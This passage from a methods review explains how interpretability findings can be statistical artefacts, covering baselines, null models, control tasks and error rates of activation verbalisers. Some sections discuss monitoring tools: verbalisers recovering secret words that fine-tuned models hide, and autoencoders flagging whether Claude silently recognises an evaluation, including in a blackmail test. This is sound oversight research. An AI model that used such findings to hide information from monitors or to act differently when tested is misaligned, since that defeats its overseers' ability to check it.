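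The shared tokens could favour agreement, because Noël chose those where even the least active SAE was fairly active. With a different selection rule, fixed before the run, the figure stayed at 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. About half of the improvement on Gemma-3-1B therefore came from the original rule. The comparison also covers only features active in all six SAEs at a common token, which were 55% of the sample on one model and 35% on the other. Noël found that the choice of token matters most for the excluded features.

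Twelve million tokens is very little training, so the six SAEs may be unrepresentative. Noël also matched features between six SAEs that Google released for Gemma-2-2B. The best of the 15 pairs agreed on the top token for 48% of matched features and the worst for 30%. Even among near-identical features, agreement reached only about 60%. A larger test corpus lowers agreement because it offers more tokens to choose from. As the corpus grew sixteenfold, agreement among Noël's own SAEs on Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%.

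Measuring the SAEs at the same token makes them comparable, but that token may still be the wrong one to use. In an early run on Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same feature and SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and Noël could not explain what distinguishes one token from another.

The size of the intervention also affects the result. Noël compared an SAE's rarest features with features of similar frequency in an untrained SAE. The rare features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. But switching off a strongly active feature changes the residual stream more than switching off a weak one. When Noël divided each effect by the size of that change, the same data gave a ratio of 1.69, which reversed the result. Both results were statistically significant.

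### A baseline that nothing can exceed

Reblitz-Richardson gives the random directions the same covariance as the model's activations to make the comparison fair, but this made the comparison impossible on Qwen. Activation entry 458 accounts for 59% of Qwen's activation variance at ordinary text positions, so nearly all the random directions point largely along that entry and score high on any subspace that contains some of it. The 95th percentile of the baseline was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.36 on Llama, where the largest entry accounts for 32% of the variance, and 0.26 on OLMo, where it accounts for 1.4%.

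Against a baseline of 0.92, even a direction that lies mostly inside the subspace looks ordinary, so a researcher would report that it is unrelated to the subspace. The baseline alone reveals the problem, before any comparison with the result. The same entry also makes different directions look alike. On Qwen, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine similarity of 0.90.

Reblitz-Richardson's main correction is to standardize the activations by dividing each entry by its own standard deviation, then recompute both the directions and the baseline. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. On OLMo, which had no dominant entry, the conclusions were the same before and after. However, standardizing also removes real differences in variance within the model.

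Changing the baseline does not always settle whether an overlap is real. In one comparison, a standardized direction scored 0.20 and its controls 0.10, which suggests a real overlap with the subspace. After every entry that held more than 5% of the variance was removed, the direction scored 0.21 but the controls scored 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests no real overlap. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no change of baseline can resolve such a case, and that the researcher has to change the prompt format or the position.

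A dominant entry can also cause a false alarm. Llama's 32% describes ordinary text positions, but Reblitz-Richardson suspected every geometric measurement on that model because of it, including those at the token before the reply. Standardizing moved the baseline there only from 0.148 to 0.114, so those measurements could be kept. Reblitz-Richardson counts this among the six failures, although the mistake would have been to discard a sound result.

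### Parts that add up to too much

Reblitz-Richardson added up what every component of OLMo-3 contributed to the residual stream in one direction, and divided the sum by the amount present in that direction at a later layer. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05. It still passed the programme's check, which only required a value of at least 0.90.

A simple sum of outputs leaves out some rescaling steps. Llama and Qwen add each block's output to the residual stream unchanged, and the sum comes to about 1. OLMo-3 rescales the output to a standard size before adding it. Suppose two heads produce 2 and 1 in the chosen direction, and the model then divides the block's output by 3. The heads contribute 0.67 and 0.33, but a researcher who measures their outputs before the rescaling overstates each contribution by a factor of three.

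For a given token, the rescaling is multiplication by fixed numbers, so the correction is exact:

contribution = output before rescaling × γ ÷ √(mean of x² + ε)

where x is the block's whole output, γ is a set of learned multipliers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this correction the sum was 0.9999. The MLP layers' share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384, so dividing everything by 3.05 would not have been enough.

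Reblitz-Richardson's check now requires a sum between 0.90 and 1.10. This catches overshoot but misses errors of opposite sign that cancel, so individual parts can be wrong even when the sum is 1.

### The operating point

The operating point is the level of an outcome before the researcher intervenes. On GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether an intervention could change the model's decision in either direction. Pushing it towards refusal worked in 7 of 7 cases, and pushing it away worked in 0 of 7. The asymmetry score was 1.0, as if the decision could move in only one direction.

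The confidence interval gave the problem away, because its width was zero. Reblitz-Richardson had computed it by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases. A sample drawn from seven failures always consists of failures, so the score never varied. A zero count is better described by the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit for 0 successes in n trials at about 3/n. For 0 of 7 that is 43%. (The rule is rough for such small samples, and the exact limit is 35%.)

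The two arms would not have been comparable even with a larger sample. The upward push started from cases where the model normally complied but could easily change, while the downward push started from cases where it already refused almost every time. An outcome far past its threshold takes a stronger push to reverse than one close to it, so the score reflected the choice of cases.

The usual remedy is to pick cases in which the outcome occurs about half the time. Only 5.6% of the test items fell in the middle range for GPT-OSS, so Reblitz-Richardson instead used a series of interventions of increasing strength. The strongest changed the decision in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated on the same items. Six of ten is compatible with a true rate between 26% and 88%, a wide range, but it no longer suggests that the decision is irreversible. Reblitz-Richardson does not report a corrected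 asymmetry, because the score cannot be interpreted while one arm is at the ceiling.

Reblitz-Richardson then revised the correction to keep only the count of changed decisions. The activations had also moved steadily along the refusal direction as the intervention grew stronger, which looked like supporting evidence, but about one in five random directions showed just as much movement.

On Llama, saturation instead made a working patch appear broken. The refusal outcome was already between 0.83 and 1.0 before any intervention, and patching changed it by amounts that varied widely in size and sign, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The same patch changed the model's moral judgement consistently. From the saved data, Reblitz-Richardson calculated a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9 for a ratio meant to lie between 0 and 1, and found that no practical number of new cases would narrow it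 enough.

### Layer depth

Reblitz-Richardson also used the asymmetry score to compare Llama with OLMo. A positive score means patches towards refusal have more effect than patches away from it. At layer 16, Llama scored 0.82 and OLMo −0.20. The difference of 1.03 (95% interval 0.16 to 1.61) suggested that Llama has a one-way mechanism that OLMo lacks.

A sweep through the layers suggested instead that patching Llama at layer 16 was too late, because its decision was apparently fixed before then. Patches away from refusal had a clear effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 but almost none at layer 16 (−0.014), whereas they still had a large effect on OLMo at layer 16 (−0.62). Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison at layer 12, before either model's decision was fixed. Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, and the difference fell from 1.03 to 0.26.

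The 0.26 has no confidence interval, so it is unclear whether the two models differ. The size of the underlying effects is also uncertain, because the effect on Llama at layer 12 was −0.11 in the sweep and −0.57 in the repeated comparison. OLMo's score changed from −0.20 to −0.54 between the layers, although its decision was not settled before layer 16. The score therefore depends on depth even before the decision, and using the same layer number in two models does not guarantee that they are at the same stage. Comparisons between layers can also go wrong within a single model, and one of them led to an erratum for an earlier paper by the same author.

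### A second model used as reader

An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. It is a mistake to treat its answers as facts about the target, because they may come from the input text or from the verbaliser's own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods for describing activations in words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified model, while LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations. Earlier evaluations had used factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a model that received the text but no activations. With Llama, the text-only model answered 64% correctly, compared with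 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, the text-only model did better than both methods.

They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama that saw only the reconstruction again averaged 64%. A verbaliser could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. This does not prove that LIT works that way, but it means that a high score is not evidence against that explanation.

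For a sharper test, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and trained target models on their biographies. In one version, each person's details fit their name: Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the other, the details are shuffled, so he comes from France and likes skiing. When LIT read the activations of the model trained on the shuffled biographies, it named the country the model had learned in 3% of cases and the country that fitted the name in 94%. Those 94% of answers cannot describe what the model had learned from the biographies. The gap was smaller for details that are harder to guess from a name, such as favourite food (3% against 17%).

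In a third version, the names and all the details were fantasy words, and both methods scored zero on everything. The target could complete 50% to 92% of the facts, depending on the kind of detail. The zero is weaker evidence than the 94%, because the activations came from the sentence "My name is …" and may have contained little about the person's food or country. In a similar dataset with at most ten options per question, a probe on such activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

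Li and colleagues next taught the fantasy world to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had learned about this world, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% on people who were new to the verbaliser. The scores hardly depended on whether the target had the knowledge that the method was supposed to read. The scoring rule adds to the problem, because Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and counts as correct if any of them is right. On the shuffled biographies it scored 24% for favourite sport, but a model that guessed the same number of times without activations scored 19%.

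No corrected scores exist to replace the old ones, so the correction is a better test, with a text-only baseline and with information that the target has but the text and the verbaliser lack. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and methods that others have since developed further. For example, *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces verbalisers trained on several kinds of task and evaluates them on information absent from the input text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states more generally that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations contain something the transcript lacks, such as a secret that the model acquired in fine-tuning.

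*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a natural language autoencoder, which is a verbaliser trained together with a second network that rebuilds the activation from the description. The test used three copies of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbaliser named each copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions. All three copies processed identical text, so recovering the text cannot explain why the verbaliser named different words.

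Such hit rates still need a false-positive rate for comparison. In a similar experiment, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that mentions of the wrong secret word were rare except for "book" and "song". On one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies trained on a different secret word. A researcher who looked only at the copy trained on "book" would have overestimated how well the method works.

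*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses invented details, such as a wrong date or the wrong host for an award ceremony. Its method turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from that text alone. People can inspect the text to see whether an error arose in reading the activation or in answering the question. On Llama, the method scored 0.62 on average, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier verbaliser. However, the model that judged the answers also supplied the training rewards, and more than a third of the reconstructed texts consisted largely of repeated phrases. The score also measures how well the method recovers the input text, so a high value would not resolve Li and colleagues' objection.

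Verbalisers can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned verbalisers with blind spots for particular concepts, and separates whether a concept is present from whether the verbaliser names it. If a verbaliser does not mention a concept, the researcher still needs a positive control before concluding that the concept is absent, as with the low projection scores on OLMo.

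## Tests that show how likely a result is to be an artefact

Untrained models, random directions and control tasks guard against meaningless high scores by estimating what an instrument would return if the property were absent. Positive controls and minimum detectable effects guard against meaningless low scores.

| Test | What the researcher does | Explanation the test can exclude |
|---|---|---|
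| Untrained model | Runs the same instrument on a network with random weights | The score comes from the input, the architecture or the instrument, and training adds nothing |
| Random direction | Replaces the chosen direction with random ones | Any direction in the layer would score as high |
| Control task | Trains the same probe on arbitrary labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn any labels |
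| Positive control | Runs the instrument where the property is known to be present | The score is low because the instrument cannot detect the property |
| Minimum detectable effect | Calculates the smallest effect the experiment would usually detect | The score is low because the sample is too small |

### Two differences from a baseline

Suppose a researcher tests whether a direction in one layer of GPT-2 small carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and obtains an IIA of 0.48. Random directions in the same layer score 0.38, and the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model scores 0.33. (Both baselines are invented for illustration.) The researcher can then report two differences:

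score − random-direction score = 0.48 − 0.38 = 0.10

score − untrained-model score = 0.48 − 0.33 = 0.15

The chosen direction does 10 points better than an arbitrary one, and the trained model does 15 points better than an untrained one. One comparison can't replace the other, as the BERT experiment with neuron 221 shows: the layer as a whole had clearly learned to group similar sentences, but its neurons did no better than random directions.

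Each difference is less certain than the scores it comes from. If every score has a standard error of 0.03, a difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.042, and the 95% interval for the difference of 0.10 runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The baseline must also be low enough for a difference to show, and the Qwen baseline of 0.92 was saturated.

### A dead salmon and a randomised BERT

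In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis tested for correlations between its activations and whether the review was favourable. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a probe trained on the activations also did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it would not rule out results that are far above chance yet no better than those of a random network.

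For these, the paper proposes a test against null models, which keep the network's architecture and destroy what it has learned. The researcher scores the trained model, then repeats the whole procedure on B null models and counts how many score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099. Either number of models is enough for one test at the 0.05 level. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies the Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null models.

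Three probing experiments, each with 100 null models, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Their advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat probes on the random copies only in the middle layers.

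In the third experiment, a probe on the small language model Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings (the starting vectors for each token) but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers ended significantly higher than the random ones. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but most of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

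A null model with everything randomised tests whether training matters at all, and one that keeps only the embeddings tests whether the layers contribute. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes little compute. Rotation is a useful null for claims about single neurons, but not for claims that rest on a linear probe, because the probe can rotate its own weights to match and do equally well.

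*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations were considered and how errors count, then report the uncertainty and the rival hypotheses that remain. A small example shows why null models are not sufficient. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly, so the researcher has to intervene to tell them apart. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 and is ruled out. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A.

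The proposal requires people to disclose their choice of questions, but the paper acknowledges that they can still choose ones that favour a preferred explanation. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained-model test to SAEs. They compared Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. The first had every weight redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and the third was the model before its first training step. They also ran the trained model on noise as a control, replacing each token's vector with new random numbers every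 time the token occurred.

For 100 features from each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the feature. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to classify whether the marks showed where the feature was active. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The noise control shows that the procedure does not give everything a high score, but the random versions show that a feature can score well even when the network has learned nothing.

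Heap and colleagues still found a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. Most features in the random models responded to one token or a few at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The average score did not reflect this difference because a feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to explain in any network.

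Other experiments found a clearer separation between trained and random models. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by such scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the gap was also wider for the smallest models than for the largest. Researchers therefore have to run the baseline again for each model size and type of data, because a null result in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

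### Flexible maps and control tasks

IIA has the same weakness when the researcher trains a map to find the variable. If the map is linear, a high IIA supports the claim that the variable lies along certain directions. A flexible non-linear map can itself compute the variable from whatever the activations retain about the input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, obtained an IIA of over 80% with such maps on randomly initialised models. They conclude that the method is vacuous without some constraint on the map. Allowing only linear maps restores the test, but it assumes that models store information linearly and will miss anything they store in another form. A researcher who wants to allow non-linear maps can report the IIA at several levels of flexibility, each with a baseline from an untrained model.

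Researchers met this problem with probes years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to train each probe a second time on arbitrary labels. For a part-of-speech probe, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. No grammar could help to predict these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. They called the difference selectivity:

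selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. On a harder task, finding which words depend on each other grammatically, the neural networks were more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task. It ranked worst of the probes by selectivity but best when compared with random models. The two tests disagree because Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that activations contain nothing about the control labels, although the labels depend on the word and activations usually contain information about which word the model has just read. A high control score may therefore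 come from the activations as well as from the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, suggested instead measuring how many bits are needed to transmit the labels with the help of the activations. This number rises if the probe needs much data or a complicated rule, so researchers no longer have to tune the probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones preserve the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe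 can still use position to predict them. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A control with fully random labels would have been easier to beat and would not have tested for the suspected shortcut.

Comparing a probe with a control sometimes clearly rules out memorisation by the probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones were at least 99.97% accurate, while the accuracy of control probes of the same size stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

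### What a high score on an untrained network proves

A high score on an untrained network proves that the score does not require training. The score is not necessarily an artefact, because the layers of a random network preserve many of the differences between the real texts it receives. For example, "superb" and "dreadful" have different vectors even if both vectors are random, so a probe trained on enough labelled reviews can learn which word accompanies praise.

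A linear probe may recover sentiment from a layer even when the network's weights are random. Evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment therefore has to come from the difference between the probe's results on the trained network and on a random one.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the structure in random transformers. Language may consist of many rare features packed into fewer dimensions, and random layers may preserve that packing. Random layers may instead make their input sparser, creating structure that an SAE can find. The team used toy models to show that both explanations are plausible, but did not establish which applies to Pythia. If the first explanation is right, the SAEs described the text correctly, and the mistake would be to report that structure as something the model had learned.

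The difference 0.48 − 0.33 = 0.15 is how much training raises the score. It doesn't show that 0.33 of the score was inherited and only 0.15 learned, because training can also replace inherited structure. For example, a layer might store the identity of the words before training and only their grammatical number afterwards. If the instrument scored 0.33 on both versions, the difference would be zero, even though everything it measured in the trained model was learned.

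### Positive controls and the smallest detectable effect

The most direct way to get a positive control is to put the property into the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) did this for a verbaliser trained as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They added directions for 58 concepts to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether the verbaliser named each concept. It had been trained on layer 24 but named the concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. It also did better with an early layer on six models that others had fine-tuned to keep a secret word. If such a verbaliser does not mention a concept at layer 24, the concept may still be present at an earlier layer.

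Bazzani and Mossing added the directions at several strengths. The weakest strength that an instrument detects is its detection limit, and a negative result is not evidence against anything weaker. The limit is only a guide to natural cases, since a concept the model forms by itself may be harder to read than one a researcher has added.

They also tested whether the verbaliser can report more than the text makes obvious. Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate with the verbaliser's descriptions than with the text. This partly answers Li and colleagues, whose text-only model had matched the verbalisers. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the information was in the text and the activations only made it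 easier for Qwen to use.

For a numerical effect, the researcher can calculate the detection limit. With the usual 5% significance threshold, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about this size:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

Suppose a model refuses about half of a set of requests, and a researcher compares its refusal rate on 200 requests with a steering vector and 200 without. The standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is 14 points. If the difference is not significant, the vector could still change the refusal rate by 10 points. With 5,000 requests in each group, the minimum detectable effect falls to 2.8 points.

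### From test results to probabilities

Passing a test makes an artefact less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds of artefact after a pass = prior odds × P(pass if artefact) ÷ P(pass if genuine)

Suppose a finding is as likely to be an artefact as not, so the prior odds that it is an artefact are 1 to 1. If 30% of artefacts and 90% of genuine findings pass a test, a pass lowers those odds to 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. A failure is more informative, because 70% of artefacts and 10% of genuine findings fail, which raises the odds to 7 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

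A second test with the same rates lowers the probability that the result is an artefact to 10% if it is independent of the first, meaning that an artefact that has passed the first test is no more likely than any other to pass the second. If both tests have the same fault, artefacts that pass the first because of it will also pass the second. In the extreme case, the second test always gives the same result as the first, and the probability stays at 25%. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence against an artefact when the methods share a fault.

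The prior probability that a result is an artefact matters as much as the tests. If four out of five findings of a given kind are artefacts, a finding that passes the same test still has a 57% probability of being one.

A researcher can measure P(pass if artefact) by applying the test to many results from networks that lack the property and counting how many pass. Measuring P(pass if genuine) requires networks that certainly have the property, such as transformers compiled from known programs or models fine-tuned to hold a secret. The null-model test in *The Dead Salmons* limits P(pass if artefact) by design, because at a threshold of 5% it passes at most 5% of results that amount to random computation. But some artefacts occur only in trained models. A dominant activation entry like the one in Qwen may be absent from a random copy, so an artefact it causes could pass far more than 5% of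 the time.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. If none of 20 known artefacts passes a test, the true pass rate for artefacts could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if 90% of genuine findings pass and a result is equally likely to be genuine or an artefact before testing, a result that passes still has a 14% probability of being an artefact.

Few studies measure both rates. Heap and colleagues, for example, compare average scores, which is enough to show that the scores discriminate poorly in many settings. The formula requires the share of features that score above a fixed pass mark in trained models and the same share in random models.

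### Error rates of natural language autoencoders

NLAs are a useful case because many claims in their descriptions are about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They applied it to the last ten tokens of each text, had another model judge whether the claims made at the final token were true, and counted how often each claim also appeared at the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more often true, and claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations.

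Recurrence can therefore serve as a test, but how far a pass can be trusted depends on how many claims are false to begin with. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models:

| Model whose activations the NLA describes | Claims the text does not support or contradicts | Correct continuation picked out of ten, from the description alone |
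|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions contain enough information to identify how the text continues, but most of their individual claims have no basis in the text. For example, one text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description gives three other names for him.

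If claims recurred at the rates in the example above, 0.3 for false claims and 0.9 for true ones, a recurring claim would still have a 52% probability of being unsupported on Gemma-3-27B and 81% on Qwen. These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because a model can represent something that is not in the text, such as a rhyme it plans to use, and a check against the text counts a correct report of this as unsupported. They are optimistic in another, because ten adjacent tokens are not independent tests. The activations reflect almost the same text and the same verbaliser describes them all, so a verbaliser that tends to mention "book" may do so at every token.

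Accurate reconstruction of an activation from its description is weak evidence that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA whose initial training used only implausible statements. It later rebuilt activations almost as accurately as ordinary NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. If true and false descriptions pass a test almost equally often, the ratio in the formula is close to 1, and a pass barely changes how likely the result is to be an artefact. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, they found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found that the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed roughly constant.

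The errors that a passed test rules out also depend on the rival description. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the true description of an activation scored higher on reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Reconstruction is therefore much better at detecting a description of the wrong activation than a wrong detail about the right one.

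Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. The verbaliser then became less sensitive to the concepts they had added to the model. When they applied the same reward throughout training, its descriptions became vague. An instrument that makes fewer false claims may therefore miss more true ones, so the rates of false claims and of misses both need measuring again after such a change.

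Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also estimated a false-positive rate for the claim that Claude recognises a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any sampled token referred to an evaluation. They flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Claude's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

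*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, gives a rate of 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. With these rates and even prior odds, a flagged transcript has an 87% probability of coming from the benchmark, or 65% if the false-positive rate is really 14%. An unflagged transcript still has a 44% probability of coming from the benchmark, so the absence of a flag is hardly evidence. These probabilities concern only where a transcript came from. Claude's beliefs can't be observed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the flags only to compare conditions. In support of that use, they found that flags became more frequent when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and less frequent when they steered it away.

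The rates also depend on the number of tokens sampled, which was 50. If false flags occurred independently at each token, sampling 500 would raise the false-positive rate from 4% to about 34%. But a sample of 50 can miss the relevant tokens. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude mentioned an evaluation in its written reasoning more often than the NLA flagged one, apparently because the sample seldom included tokens from the sentences that mentioned it.

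## Scales for labelling findings

A label can record how likely a result is to be an artefact, or how strong a claim the result would support if it were sound. A finding can rate well on one of these and poorly on the other. In *Refit the Probe*, for example, the probes for odd or even counts did far better than their controls, which makes an artefact very unlikely. But the result supports only the modest claim that the activations contain the answer, which the model may or may not use.

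With the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. A high IIA would normally support a strong claim about what the network computes, because it comes from an intervention. A scale that ranks findings by type of evidence would therefore still place this result above one from a probe.

### The Mechanistic Validity scale

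The most detailed scale for interpretability comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website with criteria for claims that a component carries out some computation in a model. It groups about 27 criteria under five headings: whether the claimed thing is well defined, whether the instrument is trustworthy, whether the experiments establish a cause, whether the result generalises, and whether the wording fits the evidence. A claim then receives one of five grades. The requirements are cumulative, and Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* gives them as follows:

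| Grade | Main requirements beyond the previous grade | Example from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement | A probe or SAE feature without any intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the component changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size, and the effect is large | Most published circuits |
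| Mechanistically supported | The component alone reproduces the behaviour; ablating it harms other behaviours much less; the result holds across prompts, ablation methods or random seeds (at least two of the three); the main score has a confidence interval | A circuit in GPT-2 for comparing years |
| Triangulated | Two methods with different assumptions agree; the result holds on new prompts or another model size; different methods confirm at least two predictions | Induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text |
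| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction, and have tested where the mechanism stops working | A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition |

Two more verdicts are not part of this order. "Underdetermined" means several explanations fit the evidence about equally well. The site's example is a circuit that completes Python documentation, which might track variable names or just copy from a fixed position. "Disconfirmed" means a prediction failed or the result turned out to be an artefact. The scale therefore has no verdict for a result that is only suspected of being an artefact.

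The weakest of the five areas limits the grade. A claim based on an unreliable measurement stays at Proposed, however good the rest of the evidence is. New evidence can also lower a grade.

A verdict needs a tag as well, for the kind of claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V1 — Level Declaration* lists five:

| Tag | What the claim says | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The model behaves in a certain way | Behaviour alone |
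| Representational | A component encodes a variable | An IIA clearly above its baseline, or an equivalent |
| Causal-mechanistic | A component carries out a computation | The component is necessary and sufficient |
| Structural-mechanistic | A component's weights carry out a computation | Weights with a suitable structure, plus causal support |
| Transportable | The mechanism also exists in other contexts | At least one test of robustness |

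The tags are meant to prevent a common overstatement. Researchers measure a high IIA, which can show that a component encodes something, and then write that the component computes it.

Mechanistic Validity's home page names no author, and there is no clear sign of an accompanying paper or of other groups using the scale. Its pages, some dated 16 May 2026, do not yet agree with each other. *The Five Validity Types* places Triangulated below Mechanistically supported. It also states that no published paper has reached Validated, but *Case Studies* lists two that have. The year-comparison circuit is Mechanistically supported on one page and Causally suggestive on another. *Verdict Anatomy* has seven tags instead of five, and *Interpretive Validity* has three.

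The site also contains mistakes about the papers it grades. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported comes from ablating everything outside their 26-head circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of that circuit also gives 87% as the drop when the circuit itself is ablated, which is a different experiment. A sample verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* attributes the 87% to only three of the heads. Anyone who uses the scale should copy the requirements they choose into their own report, cite the page and its date, and take facts about a study from the study itself.

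### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, or rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to interpretability and use refusal as their example:

| Rung | What the researcher does | What the result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Checks whether activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
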